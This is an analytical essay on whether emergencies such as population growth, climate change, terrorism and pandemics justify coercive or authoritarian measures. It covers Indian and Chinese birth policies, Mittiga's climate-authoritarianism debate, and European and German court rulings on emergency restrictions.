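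*Storming the Citadels of Poverty*, a study of the Shah Commission's archive, concludes that India's programme was meant as a technical fix for poverty. Indian ministers did not think they were saving humanity either. Officials in Delhi, Washington and Beijing shared the belief that rapid population growth would ruin poor countries, and they could hold it without having read Hardin.

### Famine, food and births

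Paul Ehrlich's bestseller *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Famines did happen, including one in the West African Sahel that killed as many as 100,000 people in a year, according to The Harvard Crimson in 1974. But estimates for the whole decade come to a few million deaths, roughly a hundredth of what Ehrlich predicted. The world's population has since more than doubled, while food available per person has risen by about a quarter.

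Population forecasts were much more accurate than famine forecasts. Forecasters went wrong in how many deaths they expected population growth to cause. An article for FEE, a free-market foundation, quotes Robert McNamara, a former president of the World Bank, as warning that without government action the world's population might not stabilise below 11 billion, "a world none of us would want to live in". In 2024 the United Nations projected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

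Part of that mistake was to treat famine as a simple shortage of food. The economist Amartya Sen showed that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, when it suffered a famine, than in the years just before and after. Floods had cost labourers their wages, and food prices had risen beyond what they could afford. The century's worst famine killed some 30 million people in China around 1960, after local officials reported imaginary harvests and the state took grain based on those reports. Sen argued that a free press and an opposition would have forced the government to change course. Olson made the same objection to Heilbroner, who had held up China's government as the one able to cope.

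Births fell too, from about five per woman worldwide in the late 1960s to about 2.3 now, mostly in countries that never compelled anyone. Hardin had assumed that parents would go on gaining from an extra child. As more children survived and schooling became more expensive, many parents stopped wanting large families. In Hardin's example of herdsmen sharing a pasture, if a herdsman's private gain from another animal drops from 1 to 0.2 while his share of the damage stays at 0.3, he stops adding animals even without coercion or appeals to conscience.

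India's birth rate was still well above 30 per thousand in the mid-1980s and did not reach Singh's target of 25 until about 2002.

### Kerala and China

Sen's comparison of China with the Indian state of Kerala is the best-known evidence that coercion was unnecessary. In 1979, women had an average of 2.8 children in China and 3.0 in Kerala. By 1991, the averages were 2.0 in China and 1.8 in Kerala, which had no one-child policy. Sen credited Kerala's schools for girls, its health care and the relatively high standing of its women. He also pointed out that baby girls died at about twice the rate in China as in Kerala, and linked this to the pressure on families who wanted a son.

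The Shah Commission's figures fit his account. Kerala was the only one of India's larger states to miss its sterilisation target in 1976–77, and its operations rose by about a third while the national total tripled. Uttar Pradesh increased its operations more than sixfold, but women there still had about five children each in 1991.

The comparison between Kerala and China is not an experiment. Kerala had taught girls to read for generations, and a government that feared famine within ten years did not have time to do the same. Kerala had also run mass vasectomy camps with cash incentives in the early 1970s, so schooling may not have been the only cause of its falling birth rate. The comparison shows that birth rates can fall as fast without a one-child limit as with one, but not that they would have done so in every Chinese province.

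### Pastures that survived

In *Governing the Commons*, first published in 1990, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2009) re-examined Hardin's example of a shared pasture. She rejected the assumption that people sharing a resource will overuse it unless a state takes control or someone divides the land into private plots.

She began with two herders. If both show restraint, each gets 10, and if both overgraze, each gets nothing. If only one overgrazes, he gets 11 and the other loses 1. A government that fines every overgrazer 2 solves the problem, because cheating now pays 9 instead of 11. But suppose its inspectors judge correctly only 70% of the time and fine the innocent in the other 30% of cases. When the other herder shows restraint, the expected payoffs are

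restraint: 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 9.4

overgrazing: 11 − 0.7 × 2 = 9.6

Overgrazing is profitable again, and the herders now pay fines on top of losing grass to each other. The fine works only if the inspectors are right more than 75% of the time. Neighbours often know more than a distant official about who is cheating, so Ostrom considered a contract whose enforcement the herders pay for themselves. The contract is worthwhile as long as each herder's share of the cost is below 10.

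Elinor Ostrom's real cases included the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The villager who collected the fines kept half of them. In Alanya, Turkey, fishermen drew lots for fishing spots and then moved along one place each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. Ostrom also described commons that failed.

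Ostrom refuted the claim that ruin is inevitable, but her evidence bears less directly on births. In Törbel, the Swiss village she described, cows are easy to count and a few hundred villagers can meet to change the rules, but nobody can manage the world's population that way. The villagers also fined one another, so Törbel is a good example of what Hardin called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon."

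### What defenders can say

The Chinese government has claimed that its birth policies prevented 400 million births. Most of the fall in fertility came before the one-child limit, from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to 2.8 in 1979. That earlier fall was not simply voluntary, because officials were already pressing couples to marry late and have fewer children, and nobody knows how fast births would have fallen without any pressure. But annual births roughly halved in the eight years after the one-child limit ended, so by then the limit cannot have been keeping families small.

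Warnings can also prevent the disaster they describe. Fear of famine helped to raise money for the new wheat and rice varieties of the Green Revolution, and a forecaster whose warning leads to better harvests deserves some credit even if the predicted famine never comes. This is a better defence of the forecasts than of the coercion, because India's wheat harvest had already doubled in the decade before the sterilisation drive began.

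Hardin's defenders are also right that agreed coercion is ordinary. A fishing limit restricts people for everyone's benefit, and few of them call it tyranny. But a fisherman who breaks the limit pays a fine and can fish again next season, while a vasectomy in a village camp in 1976 was usually permanent. On the sliding scale that threshold deontologists favour, sterilisation would need far more to justify it than a fine would. Neither programme met Hardin's condition that the people affected agree to the coercion. India's government had jailed the opposition and suspended elections, and voters removed it at the first opportunity. China's government never sought its people's agreement.

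### A case without astronomical numbers

Heilbroner was concerned with the next two or three generations, and Ehrlich with people already born. None of these writers needed to appeal to 10¹⁶ future lives, and because they thought disaster likely, their arguments did not depend on tiny probabilities either. If hundreds of millions of people had been about to starve, the danger would have exceeded most of the thresholds philosophers have proposed, even counting only the living. Rejecting fanaticism and giving no weight to possible people would therefore not have answered these arguments. A critic would have had to dispute the forecast, the remedy or the government's right to impose it.

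The astronomical argument relies on the total view, which holds that each additional happy life makes the world better. On this view, population control causes a loss that its advocates in the 1970s left out. Preventing 400 million births would be an enormous loss, and only a large enough gain in humanity's chances of survival could make up for it.

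## Authoritarian government as a remedy for climate change

Later writers turned to coercion out of fear of climate change, as Hardin and Heilbroner had out of fear of population growth. In *The Climate Change Challenge and the Failure of Democracy* (2007), the Australian physician David Shearman and the philosopher Joseph Wayne Smith argued that liberal democracies would not give up economic growth in time. They saw the alternative as authoritarian government by experts, an idea they took from Plato's philosopher-rulers.

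James Lovelock, the British scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis, told The Guardian in 2010 that climate change might be as severe as a war, and that it might be necessary to "put democracy on hold for a while". The same year, the political scientist Mark Beeson published a paper on environmental authoritarianism in China and Southeast Asia. He mainly predicted that environmental damage would strengthen authoritarian rule where democracy was not well established, but he also thought that governments that simply forbade unsustainable behaviour might prove essential to civilised survival.

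The idea still has defenders. *The Dangerous Honesty we Can No Longer Avoid* (Foster, 2026) proposes "ecological epistocracy", or rule by "the climate-intelligent". Foster rejects the label "authoritarian" if it implies a tyranny in which the population has no voice.

### Safety first, democracy second

The political theorist Ross Mittiga made the most careful version of the argument. Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, did not try to show that dictators cut emissions faster. He asked when, if ever, authoritarian climate policy would be legitimate. By "authoritarian" he meant government that restricts rights, bypasses democratic procedures and concentrates power in the executive. His article appeared in the American Political Science Review, a leading journal, and drew what Good Authority's *Can democracy solve the climate crisis* describes as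 a viral backlash on Twitter. It has five steps:

1. A government is legitimate only if it keeps its citizens safe and can go on doing so. Safety includes food, water, shelter and protection from avoidable disasters. Mittiga called this foundational legitimacy.
2. A government must normally also use its power in ways that its citizens can accept, which he called contingent legitimacy. Most people now expect democracy and individual rights, but in earlier centuries many cared more about a ruler's religion or ancestry.
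3. In ordinary times a government can meet both demands. In a severe emergency they may conflict, and safety then comes first, because people have to live before they can live well.
4. Climate change is such an emergency, or may soon become one.
5. If democratic procedures or individual rights prevent an adequate response, a government may relax or suspend them, and legitimacy may even require this.

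Mittiga's precedents for the third step were Abraham Lincoln's suspension of constitutional rights during the American Civil War and the restrictions on movement during COVID-19. He cited Washington State voters' rejection of a carbon tax and the French protests against higher fuel taxes as evidence that democracy can hinder climate action.

He thought that if nothing else would work, a government might justifiably take measures such as limiting meat consumption, censoring climate disinformation and nationalising energy companies. It might also bar people with a history of climate denial from public office, or create a body able to overturn referendums against carbon taxes. He argued that any such measure must be necessary, have a reasonable chance of success and go no further than the emergency required. He called the article a warning, not an endorsement, and wrote that China's climate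 policies could not on their own make its fully authoritarian government legitimate.

In *Democracy and Climate Action*, the political scientist Macartan Humphreys identified a gap in Mittiga's argument. If no policy incompatible with a society's survival is legitimate, and only authoritarian policies are compatible with it, then democratic policies are illegitimate. It does not follow that authoritarian ones are legitimate, since there may be no legitimate policy available. Mittiga's conclusion needs the further premise that some policy is always legitimate, or that whatever survival requires is legitimate. Humphreys also doubted the first premise, since a people might legitimately choose to risk its survival for something it values more.

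He distinguished the weak claim that authoritarian measures are legitimate if nothing else can keep people safe from the strong claim that this condition is met and the measures are therefore legitimate. Mittiga's text mostly supports the weak claim, which a person can accept while believing that authoritarian rule would make climate change worse. Anyone who wants to use his article to justify an actual restriction has to supply evidence that people can't be kept safe without it.

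### Governments that cannot act and governments that will not

*Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation* (2025), by Nomi Claire Lazar, who studies emergency powers, and Jeremy Wallace, who studies China, is the main published reply. They argue that emergency powers exist for dangers so sudden that a legislature has no time to respond, whereas climate change has been building for decades and "there is time to make laws." In their view, people who want to bypass legislatures on climate believe that democracy will not act, rather than that it cannot, and are therefore rejecting democracy itself.

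Mittiga (2025), in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, responded by imagining that scientists find an asteroid likely to hit the Earth by the end of the century, and that only a worldwide effort starting now and lasting for decades can prevent catastrophe. The danger is neither sudden nor brief, but he thought it would still count as an emergency that could justify special legal powers.

He is surely right that a slow danger can be an emergency in the ordinary sense. But a parliament with decades of warning could fund the asteroid programme, raise taxes and requisition factories through normal legislation. It would need special powers only if it refused to do so. The dispute is therefore about what a government may do when the public understands the danger and still votes against every adequate response. Lazar and Wallace hold that overriding such a vote is what makes a government authoritarian,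 while Mittiga holds that a government that obeys it has failed at its most basic task.

Deadlines affect how likely that situation is. Mittiga wrote that an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C required an 80% cut in global emissions by 2030. The 2018 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, gave a figure of about 45% for carbon dioxide, relative to 2010. Governments are missing that target too, but a 45% cut is more achievable through ordinary politics than an 80% cut.

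Some of the dispute concerned what Mittiga had advocated. Lazar and Wallace linked a line in his 2024 book about "limiting reproduction" to China's one-child policy. He replied that he had meant free contraception, tax incentives and better opportunities for women, and that forced sterilisation could never pass his tests. His denial is credible, although his 2021 article had listed "population control" among the policies that respect for autonomy made unthinkable, and free contraception does not fit that description well. He also denied wanting to bar people with unorthodox climate views from office, though the article had said that governments might justifiably do so, but only under his conditions.

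By 2025 Mittiga was recommending disruptive protest and citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot and with the legal authority to set climate policy, rather than emergency rule. He thought this might be "more democratic and more authoritarian" at once, because the assemblies could impose rules that powerful people would resent. Ellis (2025), in *A Strange Defense of Climate Democracy*, also refused to choose between existing democracies and authoritarian governments. Lazar and Wallace (2025), in *A Reply to Our Critics*, answered that they were not defending existing institutions either, since one of democracy's strengths is that it can change its institutions. They also denied that eco-authoritarianism was a straw man. In a later article on Mittiga's book, Lazar argued that the book's case fails every step of a test of necessity.

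### What one country's dictatorship could achieve

Lazar and Wallace also argued that, because emissions anywhere warm the whole planet, authoritarian rule in one country could be necessary only if all countries, or at least the main emitters, adopted it too.

Some rough figures show how much this matters. By the intergovernmental panel's best estimate, every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes a year. Suppose a country responsible for 1% of that would cut its emissions steadily to zero over 30 years under an elected government, and over 20 years under an authoritarian one:

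emissions avoided = ½ × 0.4 billion tonnes × 10 years = 2 billion tonnes

warming avoided = 0.002 trillion tonnes × 0.45°C = 0.0009°C

Even if the elected government would have made no cuts during those 30 years, the warming avoided by the end of them would be less than 0.004°C. If China, which produces roughly 30% of global emissions, reached zero ten years sooner, that would avoid about 0.03°C of warming, or about 0.09°C if every country did the same.

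These figures matter for deciding how much a country should sacrifice to cut its emissions. A carbon tax that avoids a thousandth of a degree of warming may be worth having, but suspending elections for 20 years is a great sacrifice for the same result. The figures are not an argument against cutting emissions, because a free country's cuts have equally small effects and add up in the same way.

Mittiga's first step is also harder to defend because climate change is global. In *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe*, a review of Mittiga's book, Brinkmann (2025) pointed out that Bangladesh may be unable to protect its citizens from climate change however hard its government tries. Mittiga's definition would seem to make that government illegitimate because of emissions that came mostly from other countries. Brinkmann also doubted that safety and acceptability are separate standards. Every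 society tolerates some crime and danger, and how much seems to be for its citizens to decide. If so, a government cannot declare that safety has priority without first asking them how much safety they want.

### Democracies, autocracies and emissions

Mittiga and his critics also disagree about the evidence. Lazar and Wallace accused him of claiming that authoritarian governments had succeeded while citing research that showed democracies doing more. He replied that he had not claimed this and had left the question open. In his 2021 article he did call it an empirical question, but he also wrote that various authoritarian regimes had been "successful in implementing stringent climate policies".

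Simple comparisons between countries are weak evidence of how regime type affects emissions. Since 1990, carbon dioxide emissions have grown roughly fivefold both in China, a one-party state, and in India, which holds competitive elections. Emissions have fallen by about a third in the European Union, whose members were already rich and now import many goods they once made. In 2024, China added more wind and solar capacity than the rest of the world combined and also burned more than half of the world's coal.

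Statistical studies try to separate the effect of democracy from those of wealth and industry. Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer compared 185 countries from 1990 to 2004. Democracies made stronger political commitments on climate, such as ratifying treaties, but democracy's effect on emissions was ambiguous. Marina Povitkina, whom Mittiga had cited, followed 144 countries from 1970 to 2011 and found that more democratic countries had lower emissions only where corruption was low.

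Shen (2024), in *Can Autocracy Handle Climate Change?*, noted that authoritarian countries produce a growing share of global emissions. Mittiga took her study to show that economic development matters more than regime type. *Fossil-Fueled Roots of Climate Inaction in Authoritarian Regimes* traces differences among autocracies to the combination of a country's fossil fuel wealth and the limits on its ruler's power. Hafner-Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Confronting Our Common Enemy*, accepted that democracies may do better on average but did not think regime type was the main constraint, because industries that profit from carbon can capture either kind of government.

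Researchers cannot assign countries to democracy at random, and few countries change regime often enough to serve as their own comparison. The data may also be biased in favour of autocracies. According to Lazar and Wallace, Chinese officials have turned off air pollution monitors when readings rose, and some have falsified their figures. A dictator who punishes bad news will have trouble finding out whether a climate policy works. Sen identified the same weakness in China's response to famine.

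This evidence is too weak to prove that democracies cut emissions faster. But under Mittiga's argument, authoritarian measures are permissible only when they are necessary and likely to succeed. Anyone proposing them must therefore show that they meet both conditions, and the evidence in these studies falls far short of that. A defender could reply that past autocracies were not trying to stop climate change, and that one devoted to the task would do better. That may be true, but nobody knows how to create such a government or keep it devoted. Lazar and Wallace observed that people with other ideas about what humanity needs would immediately try to seize the same powers.

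### Emergencies in name and in law

Many governments have declared climate emergencies without becoming authoritarian. Mittiga reported that 2,364 jurisdictions in 40 countries, including 18 national governments, had declared one by September 2024. He took this as evidence that public authorities regard climate change as a real emergency. In the essay he was answering, Lazar and Wallace had argued that such declarations are symbolic and typically lack legal force. They compared calling something a crisis to a declaration of love, and a legal emergency to a marriage contract, which changes what the parties may do.

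The British declaration fits their description. In May 2019 the House of Commons approved a motion that declared a climate emergency but gave ministers no new powers. The following month Parliament used its normal procedures to make net zero emissions by 2050 a legal target.

In the United States, declaring a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act gives the president access to specific powers that Congress has written into other laws, but no general power to rule by decree. Reason's *Your Favorite Crisis Doesn't Justify a Dictatorship* criticised a group claiming to represent 1,313 elected officials for seeking a climate declaration that would "unlock specific statutory powers". Campaigners hoped, for example, that the president would restrict crude oil exports. President Biden never declared a climate emergency.

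Lazar and Wallace compared routine use of emergency powers to leaving a loaded gun on the table, where anyone with a cause may pick it up. The month their essay appeared, President Trump declared a national energy emergency and told agencies to use emergency powers to speed up energy production. His order covered oil, gas and coal but not wind or solar power. The law behind the order already existed, so a climate declaration by Biden would not have caused it. But the episode shows why someone worried about the climate might want emergency powers to be narrow and courts to review their use strictly.

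### Whether the argument needs extinction

Existential risk researchers have often doubted that climate change could end humanity. In *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, McLaughlin (2024) quotes Toby Ord's view that even at 13°C of warming it is "difficult to see" a direct threat to human survival, since people could still farm and live in some regions. William MacAskill thought rich countries could adapt to 7 to 10°C of warming. In 2025 the United Nations Environment Programme projected about 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies.

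McLaughlin was sceptical of this reassurance. Scientists have done relatively little research on extreme warming, and some who have studied it reached much grimmer conclusions. Ord and MacAskill also concentrated on direct effects such as heat and crop failure, but climate change could contribute to wars and epidemics that together bring down social systems, perhaps at lower temperatures. McLaughlin did not think extinction was likely, only that it was reasonable to worry about. That seems fair, but better diplomacy and public health could also reduce the danger from wars and epidemics without any restriction on emissions.

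The authoritarian argument doesn't depend on whether climate change threatens humanity's survival. As Brinkmann explains, Mittiga's book is about "political catastrophe", a scarcity so extreme that people can meet their own basic needs only by preventing others from meeting theirs. This could happen in one region while humanity as a whole survived, and people can want to prevent it without counting 10¹⁶ future lives.

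But the argument does need something close to that catastrophe. Brinkmann suspected that most of its force comes from how terrible the predicted outcome is. A patient whose doctor predicts a horrible death has to change his life, but if the doctor predicts only a somewhat worse life, he can reasonably weigh that loss against other things he values. If climate change makes people much poorer without destroying the conditions for politics, safety no longer automatically comes before rights, and Mittiga's ranking includes no rule for trading one against the other.

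Astronomical stakes would not settle whether climate change justifies authoritarian government, because they magnify the importance of a small chance of permanent climate dictatorship as much as that of climate change's small contribution to extinction risk.

### Early limits for the sake of later freedom

Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in March 2021 that protecting freedom can require stricter climate policy. A 2019 law required Germany to cut its emissions by 55% from their 1990 level by 2030, but included little detail about later cuts. Several groups of mostly young people challenged it. The court rejected their claim that the law failed to protect their lives and health, because the legislature had some discretion over how to do that. But it upheld their claim based on freedom, because the law allowed so much to be emitted by 2030 that the cuts needed later could restrict almost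 every part of life.

The reasoning depends on a fixed total. Suppose a country can emit 100 more units, currently emits 10 a year, and must cut at a steady pace until it reaches zero:

| Cuts begin | Units left | Years to reach zero | Cut required each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| now | 100 | 20 | 0.5 |
| after 5 years | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| after 8 years | 20 | 4 | 2.5 |

Waiting eight years makes the annual cuts five times as steep. People would have much less time to replace cars, boilers and factories, and the government would have to rely more on prohibitions. The court ordered the legislature to set proper targets for the period after 2030. Within months Germany raised its 2030 target to 65% and moved its target date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

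The young complainants expected to be alive after 2030, so the ruling does not depend on the claims of people who may never exist. It assumes that later governments will respect the limit on total emissions. If they ignore it, people in the 2030s escape the harsh restrictions but suffer more warming. If clean technology becomes cheap enough, late emissions cuts may not restrict anyone much.

Schmidt (2023), in *The Freedom of Future People*, extended the idea to the distant future. He defined freedom as the options a person can actually take. Freedom is usually valued because people change their minds, learn by experiment and disagree about how to live, and he argued that these reasons apply equally to people not yet born. Liberals can therefore accept limits on gas-guzzling cars today to preserve more important options later.

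If the freedom of trillions of future people counts, it could outweigh the freedom of everyone alive now, and a liberal would end up approving the coercion that liberalism is supposed to prevent. Schmidt called this the swamping objection and gave two main replies. The first is that protecting freedom now is usually the surest way to secure it later, because institutions persist and dictatorships meant to be temporary tend to last longer than planned. The second is that catastrophes destroy freedom as well as lives, so most measures that reduce catastrophic risk also protect the freedom of people alive today.

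Both replies are plausible for carbon taxes and vaccine research. But they describe what typically happens, and a defender of universal surveillance could call it an exception. Schmidt allowed that a theory could add constraints to prevent swamping, and a liberal who wants to rule out such exceptions would need those constraints.

The German case shows that judges can force a reluctant legislature to act without anyone suspending elections. It also shows that the legislature can still weaken the law afterwards. In 2024 parliament kept the overall targets but dropped the binding annual limits for individual sectors, such as transport, which had repeatedly exceeded its own.

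## Emergency restrictions before the courts: terrorism and COVID-19

German judges ruled that parliament's climate law did too little, but courts more often have to decide whether a government has restricted liberty too much. Since 1961 they have developed tests for this in cases about terrorism, a military coup and an epidemic. None of these cases concerned human extinction, but a government that restricted liberty to prevent extinction would have to pass the same tests.

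### Limiting a right and suspending it

Two treaties contain most of the rules. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights binds more than 170 countries, and the UN Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts, monitors compliance. The European Convention on Human Rights binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe, and people can take those states to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

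Under both treaties, a government can limit certain rights, such as freedom of assembly, without declaring an emergency. The European Convention requires such a limitation to have a legal basis, serve a legitimate aim such as public health, and be "necessary in a democratic society". Other measures need a derogation, which is a state's formal and temporary suspension of some human rights duties in a public emergency. A ban on large gatherings during an epidemic is usually a limitation, while locking up suspects for years without charge requires a derogation.

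The Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) interprets the Covenant's rules on derogation. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) summarises the European ones. They compare as follows:

| | Covenant, Article 4 | European Convention, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | An officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation | War or another emergency that threatens the life of the nation |
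| Measures | Only what the situation strictly requires | Only what the situation strictly requires |
| Discrimination | None based solely on race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin | No express ban, but the Court checks for it |
| Duration | Temporary | No explicit rule that the emergency must be temporary |
| Rights that no state may suspend | Life, freedom from torture and slavery, no retroactive criminal law, no prison for debt, recognition as a person before the law, freedom of thought and religion | Life (except deaths from lawful acts of war), freedom from torture and slavery, no retroactive punishment |
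| Notice | To other states, through the UN | To the Council of Europe |

Legal experts who met in Sicily in 1984 wrote more detailed rules for emergency restrictions. Their text, the UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), doesn't bind states, but lawyers often cite it. It puts the burden of justification on the state, calls for regular review by the legislature, and warns against treating the government's own judgement as conclusive. It also rules out suspending the right to life or the ban on torture "even for the asserted purpose of preserving the life of the nation". It therefore gives no support to a threshold deontologist who would permit torture once enough lives were at stake.

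The right to liberty isn't on either list of protected rights, so a state can suspend parts of it. But the Human Rights Committee held that no emergency justifies arbitrary detention, collective punishment or abandoning the presumption of innocence. It also held that detainees must still be able to ask a court to rule promptly on their detention. Jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter would almost certainly count as arbitrary. The Committee thought that ordinary limits on movement and assembly would generally be enough in a natural catastrophe or a major industrial accident.

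### What counts as an emergency

In 1957 Ireland held Gerard Lawless, a suspected member of the Irish Republican Army, for five months without trial. The European Court of Human Rights upheld Ireland's derogation from the European Convention on Human Rights in *Lawless v Ireland* (1961). It defined an emergency as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community. Ireland met that definition because a secret army was operating from its territory. The ordinary courts could not cope because people were too afraid of that army.

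Army officers seized power in Greece in 1967, suspended rights and said they were saving the country from a communist takeover. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought the Greek Case to the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases before they reached the Court. In 1969 the Commission said that the danger in a public emergency must be actual or imminent, affect the whole nation, threaten its organised life, and be so exceptional that ordinary restrictions are plainly inadequate. It examined the evidence and found that no such emergency had existed in Greece.

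A threat of human extinction would easily be serious enough to justify emergency restrictions, but a government would find it harder to show that the danger was imminent and that ordinary law could not deal with it.

### Foreign suspects after September 11

After the September 2001 attacks, the United Kingdom suspended part of the right to liberty. A new law let the home secretary detain foreigners without charge if he suspected them of international terrorism but could not deport them, usually because they might face torture at home. Eleven detainees brought *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2009. Britain had held three of them for about three years and three months.

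The government first argued that the right to liberty already allows a balance between a person's freedom and the public's safety. The Court disagreed, because the Convention lists the permitted grounds for detention, such as a criminal conviction or a pending deportation, and a government can't add to the list by pointing to the size of a threat. Even a claim that 10¹⁶ future lives were at stake would therefore not justify detention at this stage of the case.

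Britain therefore needed a valid derogation. The Court accepted that there was an emergency, although al-Qaeda had not yet attacked Britain and no other European state had derogated. An attack was "imminent" in the sense that it could come without warning at any time, and a state did not have to wait for disaster to strike. Lord Hoffmann, a British judge, had disagreed because he thought terrorists could kill many people without threatening "our institutions of government or our existence as a civil community".

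The detentions failed anyway, because some British citizens also posed a threat and the law did not allow them to be detained. Foreign suspects could also go free by leaving the country. One went home to Morocco after three days, and another moved to France after less than three months. It is hard to see why a man considered too dangerous to be free in Britain would be safe to release to France.

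The Court could reach this result without deciding how likely an attack was, since a measure that does not match the danger can't be strictly necessary. Requiring equal treatment also gives politicians a reason for restraint, because they must impose the same burden on voters. In 2005 Britain replaced the detentions with control orders, such as curfews, which applied to citizens and foreigners alike. But a government willing to detain citizens too could have avoided the charge of discrimination, and the ruling gives less guidance on how far such a government may go.

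Britain's highest court ruled in the detainees' favour in December 2004, three years after the first arrests. Its declaration did not oblige the government to free them, and most stayed in custody until March 2005.

### Lockdowns and a May Day rally

Romania formally suspended the right to freedom of movement (a "derogation") during its first COVID-19 lockdown. Cristian Terheş, a member of the European Parliament, complained that 52 days of confinement had deprived him of his liberty. In *Terheş v Romania* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that the lockdown had not deprived him of liberty, so the strict rules on detention did not apply. He could leave home for any of several listed reasons, the authorities were not monitoring him individually, and he had not described his living conditions. He had not complained about freedom of movement, the right Romania had suspended, so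 the Court did not examine the derogation.

Courts can thus apply a weaker test to a restriction that confines millions of people than to the imprisonment of one man. That seems reasonable when people may go out to shop and exercise, but it also gives governments an incentive to impose lighter restrictions on many people instead of severe ones on a few.

Switzerland didn't derogate from the European Convention on Human Rights when it banned public gatherings from 17 March to 30 May 2020. The penalty was up to three years in prison, although cantons could grant exemptions. An association of Geneva trade unions asked to hold a rally of 20 people on a bridge on May Day. An official said by telephone that the canton would refuse, and the association withdrew its request.

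In March 2022, the European Court of Human Rights ruled four to three against Switzerland in its first judgment in *Communauté genevoise d'action syndicale (CGAS) v. Switzerland*. The majority accepted that states had to protect life and act quickly against a little-known virus. But it found that the ban on public gatherings was sweeping and lasted two and a half months, and that no Swiss court had properly reviewed it. The government also could not explain why hundreds of people could work together inside a factory, with precautions, when a small outdoor rally was illegal. The majority said review by judges was "all the more vital" because parliament might not have had time for a detailed debate.

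At Switzerland's request, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights reheard *Communauté genevoise d'action syndicale (CGAS) v. Switzerland* (2023), a challenge to the country's COVID-19 ban on public gatherings. Twelve of the 17 judges dismissed the case without deciding whether the ban was proportionate. They held that the association should have waited for a formal refusal of an exemption and challenged it in the Swiss courts. Six cantons had granted exemptions to other groups.

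The five dissenting judges replied that none of those exemptions was for a political demonstration. Switzerland's highest court had dismissed an appeal by one group of climate protesters in August 2021 because the date of their protest had passed. The dissenters regretted that their own court had missed an opportunity to develop "crisis law" before the next global emergency. The 2022 judgment no longer has legal force, but its reasoning shows how some European judges think about blanket bans.

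### Copying everyone's messages

*Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021) is the closest the European Court has come to judging the universal surveillance Bostrom describes. Edward Snowden, a US intelligence contractor, had revealed that the British agency GCHQ was copying and searching huge quantities of internet traffic. The Grand Chamber held that bulk interception can be lawful, even though nearly all the people it affects are innocent. States must have "end-to-end safeguards", which include approval by a body independent of the government, limits on the search terms, and review afterwards.

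Britain's system broke the rules because a minister approved the warrants, the applications did not list the kinds of search terms, and officials could search for a named person without separate internal approval. A state can correct these procedural faults, so the ruling helps defenders of surveillance more than opponents. But the Court did not approve anything like recording everyone's conversations at home, which is far more intrusive than searching messages on a cable.

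### A hijacked airliner

In January 2003 a man in a stolen motor glider circled over Frankfurt and threatened to crash into a bank tower. He landed safely, but Germany then passed a law allowing the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a plane if its hijackers meant to use it against people on the ground. The legal scholar Oliver Lepsius asked whether the state may weigh the lives in the plane against those below.

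The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* struck down a German law that allowed the armed forces to shoot down hijacked planes. It held that parliament lacked the power to authorise this use of the armed forces, and that killing innocent passengers to save others would violate their human dignity by treating them as mere objects. The court did not weigh the number of people on board against the number who might be saved on the ground.

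The judges also rejected several arguments against this conclusion. One was that passengers consent to the risk when they board, which the judges called "an entirely preposterous fiction". Another was that the passengers would die within minutes anyway. The judges answered that a short remaining life has the same protection as a long one, and that officials on the ground could rarely be sure what was happening on board. They also refused to treat the passengers as part of the weapon.

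The claim that shooting down the plane treats its passengers as objects is disputable. Like the hundred innocent prisoners, the passengers serve no purpose in the plan, since shooting down the plane would work just as well without them on board. The judges' conclusion is easier to defend as a refusal to let the state decide whose lives to sacrifice.

The government's defenders had suggested that citizens might have to sacrifice their lives when nothing else could save society from an attack meant to destroy it. The judges said they did not need to decide this, because the law dealt with crimes and accidents that would not bring down the state. The 2006 judgment therefore does not settle whether the state could require such a sacrifice to stop an attack that could end humanity.

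### Screening DNA orders in four steps

The German judges treated a plane carrying only hijackers differently. They found that shooting it down would respect the hijackers' rights, and reached that view using the four steps of the proportionality test, which many other courts also use:

1. Does the measure have a legitimate aim?
2. Is it suitable, meaning that it can help to achieve the aim?
3. Is it necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work equally well?
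4. Is the benefit great enough to justify the burden on the people affected?

The aim was to save lives, shooting down the plane might achieve it, no milder measure would work as well, and the hijackers could stop the attack at any moment by turning away.

Suppose a country passes a law to prevent an engineered pandemic. Companies that make DNA to order must check each request against a list of dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. Only licensed laboratories may own a DNA synthesis machine. The law limits property, research and privacy, but these limits don't require a derogation, so the government doesn't have to show that an attack is imminent.

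Protecting life and health is clearly a legitimate aim. The law is probably also suitable, since Canadian scientists have built horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from DNA they ordered by mail. Attackers could still order from abroad, but the German judges required only that a measure might help in an individual case. Even a measure that lowered the risk by one in a trillion might meet that standard. The European Court's test is stricter, because it looks for reasons that are "relevant and sufficient" and rest on an acceptable assessment of the facts.

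Read strictly, the third step, necessity, rules out a restriction only if a milder measure would be equally effective. Suppose that checking orders would stop 98% of dangerous purchases, and that also requiring licences would raise this to 99%. The licences pass, because checks alone would be less effective. A government that fears extinction can nearly always say that a milder measure would leave slightly more risk. The test therefore removes only restrictions that add no protection, which may have been true of Switzerland's ban on outdoor gatherings held with precautions.

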